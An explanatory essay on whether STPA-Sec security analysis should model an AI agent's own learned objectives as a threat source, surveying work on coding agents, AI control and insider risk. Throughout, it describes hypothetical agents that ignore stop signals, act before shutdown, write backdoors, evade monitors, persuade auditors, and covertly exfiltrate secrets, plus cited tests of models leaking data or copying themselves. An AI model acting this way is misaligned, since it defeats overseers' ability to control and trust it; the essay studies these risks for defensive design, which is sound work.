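# Whether a learned controller's own objectives should be modeled as a threat source in STPA-Sec

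## How STPA-Sec works and where it places the adversary

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm before it does. The analyst models who or what controls what, identifies commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and then looks for what could cause them. STPA-Sec extends the method to security by including deliberate acts by an adversary among the possible causes. Engineers have used these methods on aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices, and researchers have recently applied STPA to AI agents that work inside the companies that build them.

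Those language-model agents pick their commands by a rule that training produced, whereas a programmer wrote the rule in an aircraft's braking software. A program whose rule comes from training is a learned controller. Its objective is whatever its choices tend to bring about across situations, which does not imply that it is conscious. The designers may not have intended that objective and may not know what it is. The question is whether a security analysis should treat the objective as a possible source of harm, alongside the intruders and forged sensor readings that STPA-Sec already covers.

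Older methods of hazard analysis focus mainly on parts that break. In the *STPA Handbook*, the practical guide to the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that complex systems also have accidents in which nothing breaks. One of their cases is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software relied on sensors in the landing legs to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the engines cut out 40 metres above the surface. Engineers could have expected the false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control, of keeping a system's behaviour within limits, and treats failed parts as only one way to lose control. This means the method does not exclude at the outset an agent that works as built but competently pursues the wrong objective.

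### Losses and hazards

The first of STPA's four steps defines the losses and hazards that the analysis should prevent. A loss is an outcome the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, a leaked secret or a ruined reputation. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. STPA separates them because designers control only part of what happens. Leveson and Thomas point out that the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind but can influence whether the plant releases radioactive material. In this example, the release is the hazard and the deaths downwind are the loss.

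For example, a company might let a software agent maintain its payments service. The loss is customers' money, and the hazard is that the service processes payments without a working audit log, which records what happened to each transfer. The company might restore the log before anything goes wrong and lose nothing. But a double charge or theft during the gap could leave no trace, so nobody could find and reverse it. STPA is a worst-case method, so that possibility is enough to make the missing log a hazard.

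Inverting the hazard gives a constraint, a condition the system must meet to prevent the hazard: the service must not process payments without a working audit log. Constraints can also cover what happens if prevention fails. If the service does run without a log, the company must detect this and limit the damage. Neither constraint specifies a solution. Leveson and Thomas advise against doing so, because analysts who commit early to one solution overlook better ones.

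*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses both forms of constraint to analyze a coding agent at a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One hazard is that safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy. The first constraint requires safeguards to match or exceed both at all times. The second requires the company to detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or narrow what the model may do.

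### The control structure

In the second step the analyst builds a control structure, which is a model of the system's controllers, controlled processes, commands and feedback. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions and gives commands to a process in order to achieve goals. The controlled process receives those commands and returns feedback. The diagram places controllers above the processes they have authority over, so commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards.

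At the payments company, the agent can give the payments service the command Deploy Change. A release engineer sits above the agent and can approve a change, block it, or revoke the agent's permission to deploy. Automated tests and the audit log supply feedback. The engineer is the agent's overseer, the general term for a person, team or program that supervises a learned controller.

The agent thus controls the service while the engineer controls the agent. This arrangement is common in STPA. For example, aircraft automation commands the brakes and takes commands from the crew. Similarly, the coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues studied changes the company's codebase under the supervision of a software engineer and an oversight team.

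Every controller has a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is what the controller believes about the process it controls, and the control algorithm is how it selects commands given those beliefs. For a human controller, these are called a mental model and a set of procedures or decision rules. The payments agent's process model would include beliefs about whether payments are currently running and whether the audit log depends on the code it is about to replace. Its control algorithm is whatever way of selecting commands it learned in training.

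A line on the diagram from the engineer to the agent shows that a channel for commands exists, but not that the agent obeys them. Leveson and Thomas insist on this distinction and note that disobedience is sometimes right. For example, a pilot may refuse an air traffic control instruction in order to keep the flight safe. They also describe control as "making purposeful decisions to achieve goals", so the method had room for goals from the beginning. In the Handbook's examples, though, the goals come with the controller's job, such as avoiding a rough landing, and none are acquired in some other way.

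### Unsafe control actions

The third step takes each command in turn and looks for situations in which it would be dangerous. An unsafe control action is a command that, given or withheld in a stated context, leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, which they hold to be provably complete, and three of them apply to Deploy Change:

- **Withholding the command.** The log has failed, and the agent does not deploy the repair.
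- **Giving the command.** The agent deploys a change that disables the log.
- **Giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The agent deploys the repair an hour late, or removes the old log before the new one is running.

The remaining type is a command, such as pressure on a brake, that stops too soon or lasts too long. Deploy Change is a single act with no duration, so an analyst would mark this type as not applicable.

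The running example is the entry *the agent deploys a change that disables the audit log while the service is processing payments*. A full entry has five parts: the controller (the agent), the type (giving the command), the command (Deploy Change, with a change that disables the log), the context (the service is processing payments) and the resulting hazard, which the analyst has yet to attach here. The analyst inverts the entry to get a constraint on this one controller, that the agent must not deploy a change that disables the audit log while the service is processing payments.

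Analysts must keep such an entry on the list even though the release engineer might well block the change, because the block could fail. They must also describe the context as the true state of the world, not the controller's beliefs. "The agent deploys the change because it wrongly thinks payments have stopped" would be a mistake because it mixes the dangerous action with one explanation of it.

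For a learned controller, that second rule means that the entry and its constraint hold whether the agent was mistaken, sabotaged or pursuing its own goal. Leveson and Thomas state that neither the control structure nor the search for unsafe control actions changes when an analyst moves from safety to security. Any disagreement about the agent's motives therefore starts in the last step, and some of the method's users hold that motives need not matter much even there.

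### Loss scenarios and the four adversary prompts

The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which describe what can lead to an unsafe control action or cause a safe one to be badly executed. Leveson and Thomas give four general causes of unsafe control actions: physical failure of the controller, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, and an incorrect process model.

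The Handbook's running example is an automatic brake controller that does not brake after an aircraft touches down. In one scenario, the controller believes the aircraft has already stopped, because the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The signal is genuine, but the controller misreads it. In another, it believes the aircraft is still in the air, because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turn too slowly to register a landing. False beliefs explain many of the scenarios throughout the Handbook. Its appendix on generating scenarios includes an instruction to determine "why the controller might be confused about the current context".

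Security enters through short additions to this search for causes. The Handbook has four of them, each at a different place in the control loop:

1. **The control algorithm.** Where the analyst has found a flaw in the way the controller selects commands, the analyst considers whether and how an adversary could have introduced it.
2. **The feedback.** The analyst considers how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the information that reaches the controller. In the aircraft case, someone forges a low wheel speed or cuts power to the sensors.
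3. **The command.** The same list of manipulations applies to what the controller sends. The brake controller gives the right command, and a denial-of-service attack, which floods or jams a channel, keeps it from arriving.
4. **The controlled process.** The adversary acts on the equipment itself, for example by injecting a command that switches the brakes into an alternate mode in which they bypass the controller.

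In every case, the adversary is a party who acts on the loop. An analyst could work through all four cases and never consider whether a well-informed controller that nobody has tampered with might select the unsafe command because it prefers the result.

The prompt about the control algorithm comes closest to covering a learned controller's own objectives, since a preference would be part of that algorithm. But it directs the analyst to whoever planted the flaw, and if an unwanted objective arose in training without anyone intending it, there is no such person. The analyst might still record the objective under the ordinary safety heading, as an inadequate control algorithm. The Handbook's entries under that heading are a faulty implementation of the specified algorithm, a faulty specification, and an algorithm that becomes inadequate as conditions change. The first two assume that somebody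 specified the algorithm, which is not true of a learned controller. How far the heading can be extended is debatable, and the Handbook does not prompt analysts to extend it to learned objectives.

STPA-Sec places the adversary outside the *controller*, but not necessarily outside the organisation. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec to move attention away from threats and towards the system structure that lets a vulnerable state arise. Young and Leveson have also counted insiders, threat sources that already hold legitimate access to the system, among the unknown threats that this approach should guard against. At the payments company, an insider could be a disgruntled employee who forges a test result so that the agent deploys a harmful change. The prompt about feedback covers exactly this case.

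Recent work that applies the method to machine learning places the adversary in the same position. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, built a tool that partly automates STPA-Sec for medical devices containing a learned model. In one of their examples, a glucose meter sends readings to a phone, which passes them to a model in the cloud that predicts an insulin dose. An attacker who alters the readings on the way can make the model recommend the wrong dose. The tool treats every component as a point where someone could inject false data into the model, searches public databases for known weaknesses in each, and writes out the steps an attacker might take. They write that in STPA-Sec "the causes are actions initiated by attackers".

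*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, reports that 11 of 15 devices examined by hand were open to false data of this kind. Here too, the model is the victim of an adversary who forces it into a wrong prediction. This scope is sensible for a dose predictor, which computes a number from a handful of readings and has little room for objectives of its own. The two papers show how analysts currently apply STPA-Sec to systems with a learned component, but they are weak evidence about what analysts should do when that component can plan, write code and issue commands.

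Carlucci and colleagues do study a system of that sort, using STPA without the security extension. They single out one unsafe control action, in which the human oversight team orders the shutdown of an agent instance too late, after it has already produced harmful output. They trace the delay to slow decision procedures and to signals that queue up or get lost before they reach the team. Both scenarios apply to an agent with any objective or none. An analyst can find this much without considering the agent's motives, and might find more by considering them.

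### What counts as a threat source

Whether an agent's objective is a threat source depends partly on what the term covers. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, sorts threat sources into four classes.

| Class | What it covers | Examples | What the analyst rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on information technology | Outsider, insider, privileged insider, competitor, supplier, nation-state | Capability, intent, targeting |
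| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | User, administrator | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, from ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond the expected limits | Sensor, controller, power supply, operating system | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Natural disasters, and failures of infrastructure that the organisation does not control | Flood, fire, telecommunications outage | Range of effects |

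The payments agent does not fit neatly into any of NIST's classes of threat source. It is software, so a crash would be structural. But disabling the log because doing so serves its objective would not be a structural failure like aging or running out of memory. It would not be accidental either, since that class covers people's errors, and the agent is not a person and its action would not be an error. The adversarial class fits the behaviour best, but the glossary defines an adversary as an "individual, group, organization, or government" that does harm or intends to, and a program is none of these.

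The gap itself matters little, because the guide dates from 2012 and NIST offers its classes as a starting point for organisations to adapt. The choice of class matters more, because it affects how an analyst assesses the threat. NIST bases the likelihood of an event on intent, capability and targeting for adversarial sources, and on historical records and other data for the other classes. Adversaries also respond to defences by waiting, picking an easier target or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. An analyst who puts the agent in the same class as a power supply has no reason to expect threat shifting from it.

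"Threat source" can also have a wider sense, meaning anything an analysis lists as a possible origin of harm, with its assumed access and capability. A power supply can be a threat source in this sense, and so can the agent. The narrower sense covers only NIST's adversarial class, so using it for the agent ascribes intent to the agent. People who use the term in different senses can disagree about whether the agent is a threat source even when they agree about the agent itself. The wider sense is better here because it lets an analyst list the agent without making any claim about its goals.

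### Three proposals under one name

"Model the agent's objectives as a threat" can mean at least three different changes to an analysis, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The lightest option is to add a question to the last step. For each unsafe control action of a learned controller, the analyst would ask whether the controller might choose it because it serves the controller's objective, even though its process model correctly represents the condition that makes the action unsafe. Such an action is an intentional unsafe control action. At the payments company, the agent's process model would correctly show that payments are running and that the change will disable the log, but the agent would deploy the change anyway, perhaps because the service runs faster without the log. Analysts can record this scenario without judging how likely it is, and STPA does not require them to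 rank the likely case above the worst one.

Listing the model as a threat source is a bigger change, because the analyst does it before looking at any particular command. The entry would state the agent's access and capability, including whether it can write directly to the audit log, edit the tests used to evaluate its own changes, or write code whose effect the release engineer would miss. This information then applies across the whole control structure, including the parts where the agent only supplies information to someone else.

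*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) comes close to this. It applies STPA to a language-model agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and works with secret code. The threat it analyzes is that the agent itself sends the code out. The paper describes the agent as capable of planning and carrying out research tasks, while "its trustworthiness is unknown". The analysis therefore treats the agent as a possible thief without claiming that it is one, just as a bank can limit what a cashier pays out without accusing the cashier of stealing.

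Assuming that the model is hostile goes further, because it specifies the model's intent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* analyses a scenario from AI control, a line of research on safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model were trying to scheme or deceive. Hostility here is a supposition for testing the safeguards, and a designer can adopt it while thinking the model is probably harmless. Asserting that the model is in fact hostile would require evidence about that particular model. It would also fit poorly with the rest of the analysis, since a company that believed it would be unlikely to give the agent the Deploy Change command.

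An argument against one of these proposals often does not apply to the others. For example, the lack of evidence that the payments agent is hostile is a good objection to assuming hostility, but not to adding the question, because an analyst can ask it of an agent with a clean record.

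## The view that the source of an unsafe action does not matter

The founders of STPA-Sec hold that designers should identify the states in which a system can come to harm and prevent them, because this works regardless of who or what would have exploited them. They took this position years before anyone gave a language model a Deploy Change command, but it also answers the question about objectives. An analyst who accepts it can constrain the payments agent's commands and leave its objective off the list of threats.

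### Vulnerabilities before threats

Engineers have usually treated safety as protection against the mistakes of well-meaning people and security as protection against the deliberate acts of hostile ones. Young and Leveson treat both as the single task of preventing losses, with the intent of whoever causes the loss as the main difference between them. Investigators may never learn that intent. A defence that relies on guessing it correctly therefore depends on something the defender knows little about and cannot control.

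Much security work relies on such guesses. A team lists the likely attackers with their motives, capabilities and targets, works out the route each would take, and puts barriers such as firewalls and encryption along it. Young and Leveson call this approach tactics. There are many possible attackers, their methods keep changing, and a team that ranks them wrongly will put its barriers in the wrong places. Teams may also assume that a defence against the most sophisticated attacker covers all lesser ones, but a simple error in the requirements may let in an amateur nobody had thought about.

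Their alternative, which they call strategy, starts from a short list of losses and works down to the vulnerabilities that could lead to them. (A vulnerability in STPA-Sec corresponds to a hazard in STPA.) They expect far fewer vulnerabilities than threats. Designers can also change their own system but rarely an attacker. Removing one vulnerability may therefore prevent an accident, an outside attack and sabotage by an employee, including attacks that nobody foresaw.

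Friendly fire illustrates the reasoning for a single command. A crew launches a missile at a friendly aircraft because it believes the aircraft is an enemy. The crew may have lost a data feed, or an enemy may have planted false signals, but the result is the same. Proponents of this view also cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. They say the automated controller registered the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were, so it gave an Increase Speed command when they were already at maximum speed. A faulty sensor could have led to the same command.

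In both examples the controller has a false belief. They show that accident and deception can lead to the same command, but they do not directly address a controller that knows the truth and gives the command anyway for its own reasons. The argument can still cover that case if the designers constrain the command itself. A launcher that cannot fire at any aircraft broadcasting a friendly code would stop a treacherous crew as well as a confused one, while better radar would help only the confused crew.

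### What follows for a learned controller

Suppose the payments company adds a check to its deployment system to reject any change that would leave the service without a working audit log. The agent has no permission to alter the check. It might submit such a change because it misunderstood which code the log depends on, because an employee forged a test result, or because the service runs faster without the log. The check rejects the change in all three cases. Adding the agent's objective to the list of threats would give the analyst one more explanation of the unsafe command, but the company would build the same check.

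The company also avoids having to find out the agent's objective. This is an advantage because intent is at least as hard to establish for a learned controller as it is for human attackers, a difficulty that Young and Leveson raised.

Their point about numbers applies less well to the payments agent. They wanted to spare analysts an endless and changing list of outsiders, but the agent is one component that is already on the control diagram, has permissions the company granted, and can be listed in one line.

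Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, give a working example of a constraint that does not depend on motive. They built a tool in which a language model drafts STPA analyses, then applied STPA to the tool itself, with the model as one of the controllers. The hazards they found include an unlogged model call, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with errors in it. To prevent the last, the tool checks each analysis and blocks the PDF and the email until the errors are gone. An engineer can override the block but must give a written justification, which the tool records. The block works the same way whether the model made the error by accident or on purpose, provided the checks can detect it.

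In general, a constraint on a command is only as good as the system's ability to recognise the unsafe version of that command and to keep the agent from getting around the constraint. A missing audit log is fairly easy to detect, but a subtle backdoor in ten thousand lines of new code is much harder, and the company cannot simply forbid the agent to write code.

If an organisation can do without a capability, it can remove the route to harm. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for an AI data centre that must withstand a nation-state. It keeps Young's earlier distinction between strategy, which puts "goals and losses first", and tactics, which puts the threat first. The team began with the steps the data centre had to perform and a generic design, removed unnecessary steps and features, and then defined what each controller must and must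 not do. The result was a centre with fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. Users would have to tolerate delays and intermittent service.

Comer and Young name a foreign state as the adversary, but several of these choices would also constrain a dishonest technician or a model that tried to send secrets out. None of the three could use a network route, because the centre has no network. This also prevents the centre from doing work that needs a live connection, such as maintaining a payments service. Their evidence is limited to the team's experience of the design process, including a claim that executives could agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months. They do not report an attack on the finished design.

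Some advocates extend this reasoning to AI safety as a whole. Jeffrey Snover wrote *AI Safety Is a Category Error* after a March 2026 workshop at MIT on STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. He was struck that the method begins by defining the system, its goals and its losses, where a loss is anything that would upset a stakeholder. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), where Snover is a fellow, summarises his complaint as people treating AI as a whole system when it is one component of a system. It quotes his advice to "stop waiting for AI to be safe" and to start building safe systems.

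This is sensible advice for a company that has to deploy an agent whose objectives it cannot verify. But the system's designers still need to know how the agent may misbehave, just as an engineer who builds a safe bridge from imperfect steel needs to know the steel's flaws.

### A coding agent analysed without a scheming model

The best practical case for the view comes from the coding-agent analysis by Carlucci and colleagues. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. The oversight team can kill an instance of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can also kill an instance, instruct the agent and change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs shell commands, which act directly on the operating system.

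The analysis defines six losses from the company's point of view and concentrates on two: loss of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. The other four are loss of reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal compliance, and adherence to the company's ethical standards and safety policies. Eight hazards could lead to these losses, and each has a matching constraint.

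| Hazard | Constraint that would prevent it |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Limit permissions to the minimum for the current task |
| The company integrates the agent's output without effective independent checks | Verify the output independently first |
| Only automated components filter monitoring data before it reaches a person | Give people data that automation alone has not filtered |
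| Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | Keep safeguards at or above the model's level |
| The agent receives a problem beyond the range in which the company has validated it | Define that range and enforce it |
| The agent works faster than overseers can detect and stop a problem | Make detection and intervention faster than any safety-relevant action |
| The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Maintain these independently of the agent |
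| Technical or operational dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | Avoid creating such dependencies |

None of the eight hazard descriptions includes the agent's objectives. An agent with too many permissions is dangerous if it is careless, if an outsider takes it over, or if it has an objective of its own. The company should reduce the permissions in all three cases.

Carlucci and colleagues trace the oversight team's late shutdown of an agent to slow decisions and delayed warnings. In the company they describe, a person reviews a flagged interaction roughly 30 minutes after it ends, and some agents work on their own for hours or even a day. An agent with no hostile purpose could do a lot of damage in that time. For the general problem of agents acting faster than people can oversee them, they propose that the company detect the gap and then slow the agent down or hold back its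 output until the overseers catch up, neither of which requires a theory of the agent's motives.

The work of Carlucci and colleagues also supports Young and Leveson's expectation that causes will greatly outnumber the states worth preventing. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios for the unsafe control actions and a second instance to group them into 35 types, but there were still only eight hazards. They treat the scenario types as candidates and do not claim to have listed them all.

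Fillingham, a co-author of the paper, explains the reasoning behind this approach in *Why Failure-Based Thinking Is Not Enough for AI Safety*. He groups misalignment with false statements and jailbreaks as ways the model itself can go wrong. He considers work on these problems important but incomplete, because accidents can also happen when nothing fails. As agents take on longer tasks, he expects the environment around the model to become the main source of systemic risk. This is a reason to spend more effort on the environment, but he does not present it as a reason to ignore the model.

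### Where motives enter the coding-agent analysis

Carlucci and colleagues did not assume a scheming model, but some of their scenario types come close to describing an agent with objectives. In one, the agent has learned to put finishing the task ahead of respecting a stop signal, and they link this tendency to the agent writing code after the engineer has told it to stop. If the agent's process model correctly shows that the engineer gave the order, writing the code is an intentional unsafe control action, whatever the analyst calls it. In another type, the controlled process detects that it is about to be shut down and acts before the shutdown is complete. In a third, the controlled process works around a restriction, which may defeat a safety control.

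Other parts of the list treat people and software less evenly. One scenario type covers a controller that knows the safe action but faces organisational or personal consequences for taking it. Carlucci and colleagues link this type only to the engineer's and the oversight team's commands. So they consider that a person might knowingly fail to take the safe action, but they include no corresponding scenario for the agent.

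The entry for backdoors has a similar gap. The unsafe control action is that the agent writes code containing vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content, and the only scenario type they link to it is excessive trust, in which a controller stops checking output because past performance was good. This could explain how a backdoor gets through review, but not why the agent would write one. An analyst who asked about the agent's reasons would probably have added at least one more cause, such as the agent writing a backdoor to keep its access open for a later task.

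The incomplete list of causes does not refute the view, because its defenders can concede this and still argue that independent code review is the right constraint. Their argument would be less convincing if a deliberate backdoor needed a different kind of review from an accidental one.

Carlucci and colleagues state a related limit of another method they used, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). FRAM looks at how normal variation in everyday work can combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed. For example, the coding agent reads the company's codebase before each task and adds its own code and tests afterwards. Over months, the tests come to reflect the agent's judgement, and any systematic bias in that judgement ends up in the tests that should catch it. An agent that set out to corrupt the tests would create the same hazard, but Carlucci and colleagues found the hazard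 without assuming such an agent.

FRAM assumes that people and systems vary because they are "doing their best under imperfect conditions". Carlucci and colleagues note that an agent which strategically adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. They also found, using FRAM, that staff gradually remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. This is reasonable if the rules have caught nothing because the problem is rare. But an agent that deliberately avoided triggering a rule would also make it look useless, and staff might then remove the rule that was constraining the agent.

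The limitation applies to FRAM and not to STPA, which considers the worst case and does not assume good faith. The FRAM findings, which are one part of the paper's argument for looking beyond the model, therefore depend on the assumption that the agent acts in good faith. That assumption is not guaranteed to hold in the company described in the paper, where attempts by agents to disable or evade monitoring are a recognised type of event.

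### Who the adversary is in recent STPA-Sec work

Other recent work treats the adversary as someone outside the model who manipulates it. The Software Engineering Institute's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2025), a podcast episode from a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of adversarial prompts that someone leaves on the internet for an AI system's search tool to find. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a talk from the same centre, lists three ways to attack an AI controller: malicious prompts, visual patterns that make a classifier err, and poisoned training data.

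Walsh and colleagues also restate Young and Leveson's central claim, writing that accidents and attacks "arise from same design flaws" and that the main difference is malicious intent. Fixing the flaw may therefore prevent both.

They then used a wargame about a swarm of drones guarding a base's perimeter to test how well defenders could do with STPA-Sec. A blue team used the method to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. A red team, with incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified form of it to design 21 attacks. The blue team had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 of the 21 succeeded at least in part. In one successful attack, the red team created ambiguous signals that drew a drone away from its route and the real threat, and the blue team had no countermeasure. Another attack, disguising enemy troops as friendly ones, failed because the blue team had given friendly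 forces a machine-readable tag.

The results give mixed support to the view that sources do not matter. A defence built around vulnerabilities should stop some attacks that nobody predicted, and this one stopped at least one, since 11 attacks were unanticipated and only ten attacks in total had any success. But the totals do not show whether the other unanticipated attacks succeeded, and Walsh and colleagues report no comparison with defenders who started from a list of threats.

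A smaller result is harder to reconcile with the view. The two teams identified the same four losses and most of the same hazards, but only the red team, which imagined an attacker, listed the hazard that a drone becomes uncontrollable. In STPA-Sec, hazards are identified in the early steps, where intent should make no difference, so the blue team could in principle have found this one without imagining an attacker. A single exercise cannot show whether the red team found it by thinking like attackers or simply because a second group looked at the system.

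All the attacks in the talk come from outsiders, who try to inject prompts into the drones' language-model agent or corrupt its memory. None starts with the agent itself, although it sits between the human operator and the tools that command the drones. Walsh and colleagues set out to study attacks by people, so their exercise is limited in what it can show about learned objectives, and the absence of attacks by the agent is not evidence that such objectives are harmless.

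### Why the founders leave intent until last

Young and Leveson have analysts consider intent at the fourth step, where the Handbook's adversary prompts also appear. The view that the source of an unsafe action does not matter is therefore accurate for the first three steps of the method but overstated for the fourth.

Some security researchers think the fourth step still does not account for intent well enough. In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) object that STPA does not capture what an attacker is trying to achieve, and that STPA-Sec does not treat intentional causes as a distinct group. They propose drawing a tree for each attacker, with the attacker's aim at the top. The analyst breaks the aim down into narrower intentions, then ways of tampering with each part of the control loop, and finally weaknesses in particular components. Each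 tree can include a profile of the attacker's skills and motivation, so the analyst can focus on attacks that such a person could carry out.

The proposal's example is a 2014 attack on a German steel mill. The intruders got in through a phishing email, moved from the general network to the production network, and caused failures that left the operators unable to stop a blast furnace. An STPA of the mill would readily identify an overheating furnace as a hazard. The tree adds the sequence of steps that someone who wanted to damage the furnace could take to overheat it, which helps a defender see where to interrupt the attack.

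Young and Leveson reply that they leave intent until last on purpose. An analyst who starts with attackers will tend to think of familiar ones and protect what those attackers are known to target. By the fourth step, the analyst knows which commands are dangerous and in what situations, and can ask who might want to cause each one. Young and Leveson see the main danger in the narrowing that Altawairqi and Maarek count as a benefit. Altawairqi and Maarek also recognise this risk, and say that a profile should not stop analysts from exploring other kinds of attacker.

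The reply is persuasive about the order in which to do the analysis. If Carlucci and colleagues had begun with a scheming agent, they might have spent their effort on deception and overlooked the slow decision procedure that delays a shutdown. A company that fixed only the problems a scheming agent would exploit could still lose control of a well-behaved one.

But this argument supports asking about intent late, not leaving the question out. The lightest proposal for modelling an agent's objectives adds a question in the fourth step, after the analyst has finished the losses, the control structure and the unsafe control actions. At that stage the question cannot distort the earlier work, so the warning about early fixation does not apply to it. The warning applies more to listing the agent as a threat source before looking at any command, and most to building the whole analysis around a hostile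 model.

A defender of the view who rejects even the late question must also claim that the answer would almost never change what the designers build. This is plausible for the payments company's audit-log check, because the check examines only the change, not the reason for it. It is less obvious for a constraint that relies on the agent's cooperation or on a reviewer whom the agent could mislead.

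## The view that the model should be analysed as a possible insider

The audit-log check stops the payments agent whatever its objective, partly because the agent has no permission to alter the check. Few of a company's safeguards are that well isolated. The release engineer who approves a change may rely on the agent's own summary of it. The agent may have written the tests for the change, and it may learn from old incident reports which alerts nobody answers. It gains these advantages in the course of its work, whereas an outsider would have to break in to get them.

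Supporters of the insider view consider this position reason enough to list the agent as a threat source. They need to show only that training may have given it a harmful objective and that nobody can yet rule this out.

### Access first, motive second

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) make this argument to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reduce the official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access to something valuable, and actions that damage national security. Malice is not required, because the definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee who leaves a secret file on a train is therefore an insider risk, just as a spy is.

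Models already have the access an insider has. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and agents that its staff build may work with its most sensitive unclassified data. Insider access also includes a "special understanding" of an organisation's weak points. One human case that Pistillo and colleagues cite is that of a San Francisco network engineer who had legitimate access to the city's whole network and denied others administrative control over parts of it.

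They support the second element with tests in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They also caution that behaviour in an adversarial test may not carry over to deployment. The case for an insider analysis still holds, because without one nobody examines what the best-placed component in the system could do, and adding the agent to the list of threat sources takes only a line in a document and some hours of an analyst's time.

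Calling the payments agent an insider can sound like an accusation. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, apply the methods of personnel security, which manages the risks from an organisation's own staff, to AI systems. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest replacing "person" with "entity" to cover AI. Under that definition, calling the agent an insider implies that it has done something wrong or intends to. But they note that the UK's authority on personnel security changed its definition in 2023, so that anyone with authorised access or knowledge is an insider and only the dangerous minority are "insider threats". The cautious version of the view needs only this broader sense, in which the agent is an insider because of its permissions.

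### A research agent of unknown trustworthiness

The closest published analysis is Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for research on secret code. Mylius calls the method STPA rather than STPA-Sec, although the analysis is about theft and he avoids the word "accident" in the glossary to cover deliberate misuse.

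The model of the company has 14 entities. Four are people or teams: the developer who uses the agent, a blue team that maintains the safeguards, a red team that attacks them before deployment, and an auditor who inspects suspicious work. Four are language models: the agent, a weaker model that checks its work and that Mylius assumes to be incapable of scheming, a second instance of the weaker model that can rewrite suspicious code, and a second instance of the agent that also checks work but might collude with the first. The other six are software that routes messages, an automated code review, a program that periodically tests the monitors, the file store, the deployment environment and the internet.

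Mylius lists six losses to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the capacity to operate. The worked example covers the loss of intellectual property. The paper shows four of the 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, opens an unauthorised communication channel, hides sensitive data in output that looks harmless, or puts backdoors in the company's systems.

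Unlike these hazards, the eight that Carlucci and colleagues found for their coding agent also apply to a well-meaning agent. Such an agent might send out a secret file by mistake, but it would be unlikely to hide one in harmless-looking output. Mylius assumes that a threat model already exists and takes the hazards from it, so the agent's possible aims shape the analysis from the first step, much earlier than Young and Leveson would allow.

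Mylius then develops four unsafe control actions into loss scenarios, chosen to show a range of causes.

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The blue team delays a shutdown after the agent tries to send data out | Staff want to finish valuable research, so they keep the agent running under closer watch | Commercial pressure |
| A command to reset the agent's memory between tasks has no effect | The reset function has a bug, and nothing confirms that the reset worked | Software bug |
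| An audit request comes back with the answer that malicious work is trustworthy | The agent has persuaded the auditor to pass the work | The agent's aims |
| The agent uses file storage to carry information across memory resets | The agent does this covertly, and the monitoring misses it | The agent's aims |

Two of the four scenarios, the pressure and the bug, would appear in an analysis that never considered the agent's objective. So Young and Leveson's warning that analysts who start from an attacker will see only the attacker did not come true here, at least not completely. The even split doesn't show how often agents' aims matter, because Mylius picked the examples for variety. Both scenarios also do more damage if the agent is untrustworthy. Memory that survives a reset is a privacy or quality problem with a harmless agent, but Mylius's concern is that an untrustworthy one could use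 it to accumulate secrets over many tasks.

Mylius's scenario of the persuaded auditor is the most useful one for the insider view. In the four STPA-Sec prompts, an adversary corrupts a controller's feedback by tampering with it. An analyst who expects tampering would look for forged or altered messages between the agent and the auditor, but in Mylius's scenario every message is genuine and arrives through an authorised channel. The company can change all three causes: the channel exposes the auditor to persuasion, the same auditor deals with the agent repeatedly, and nobody checks the auditor's verdict.

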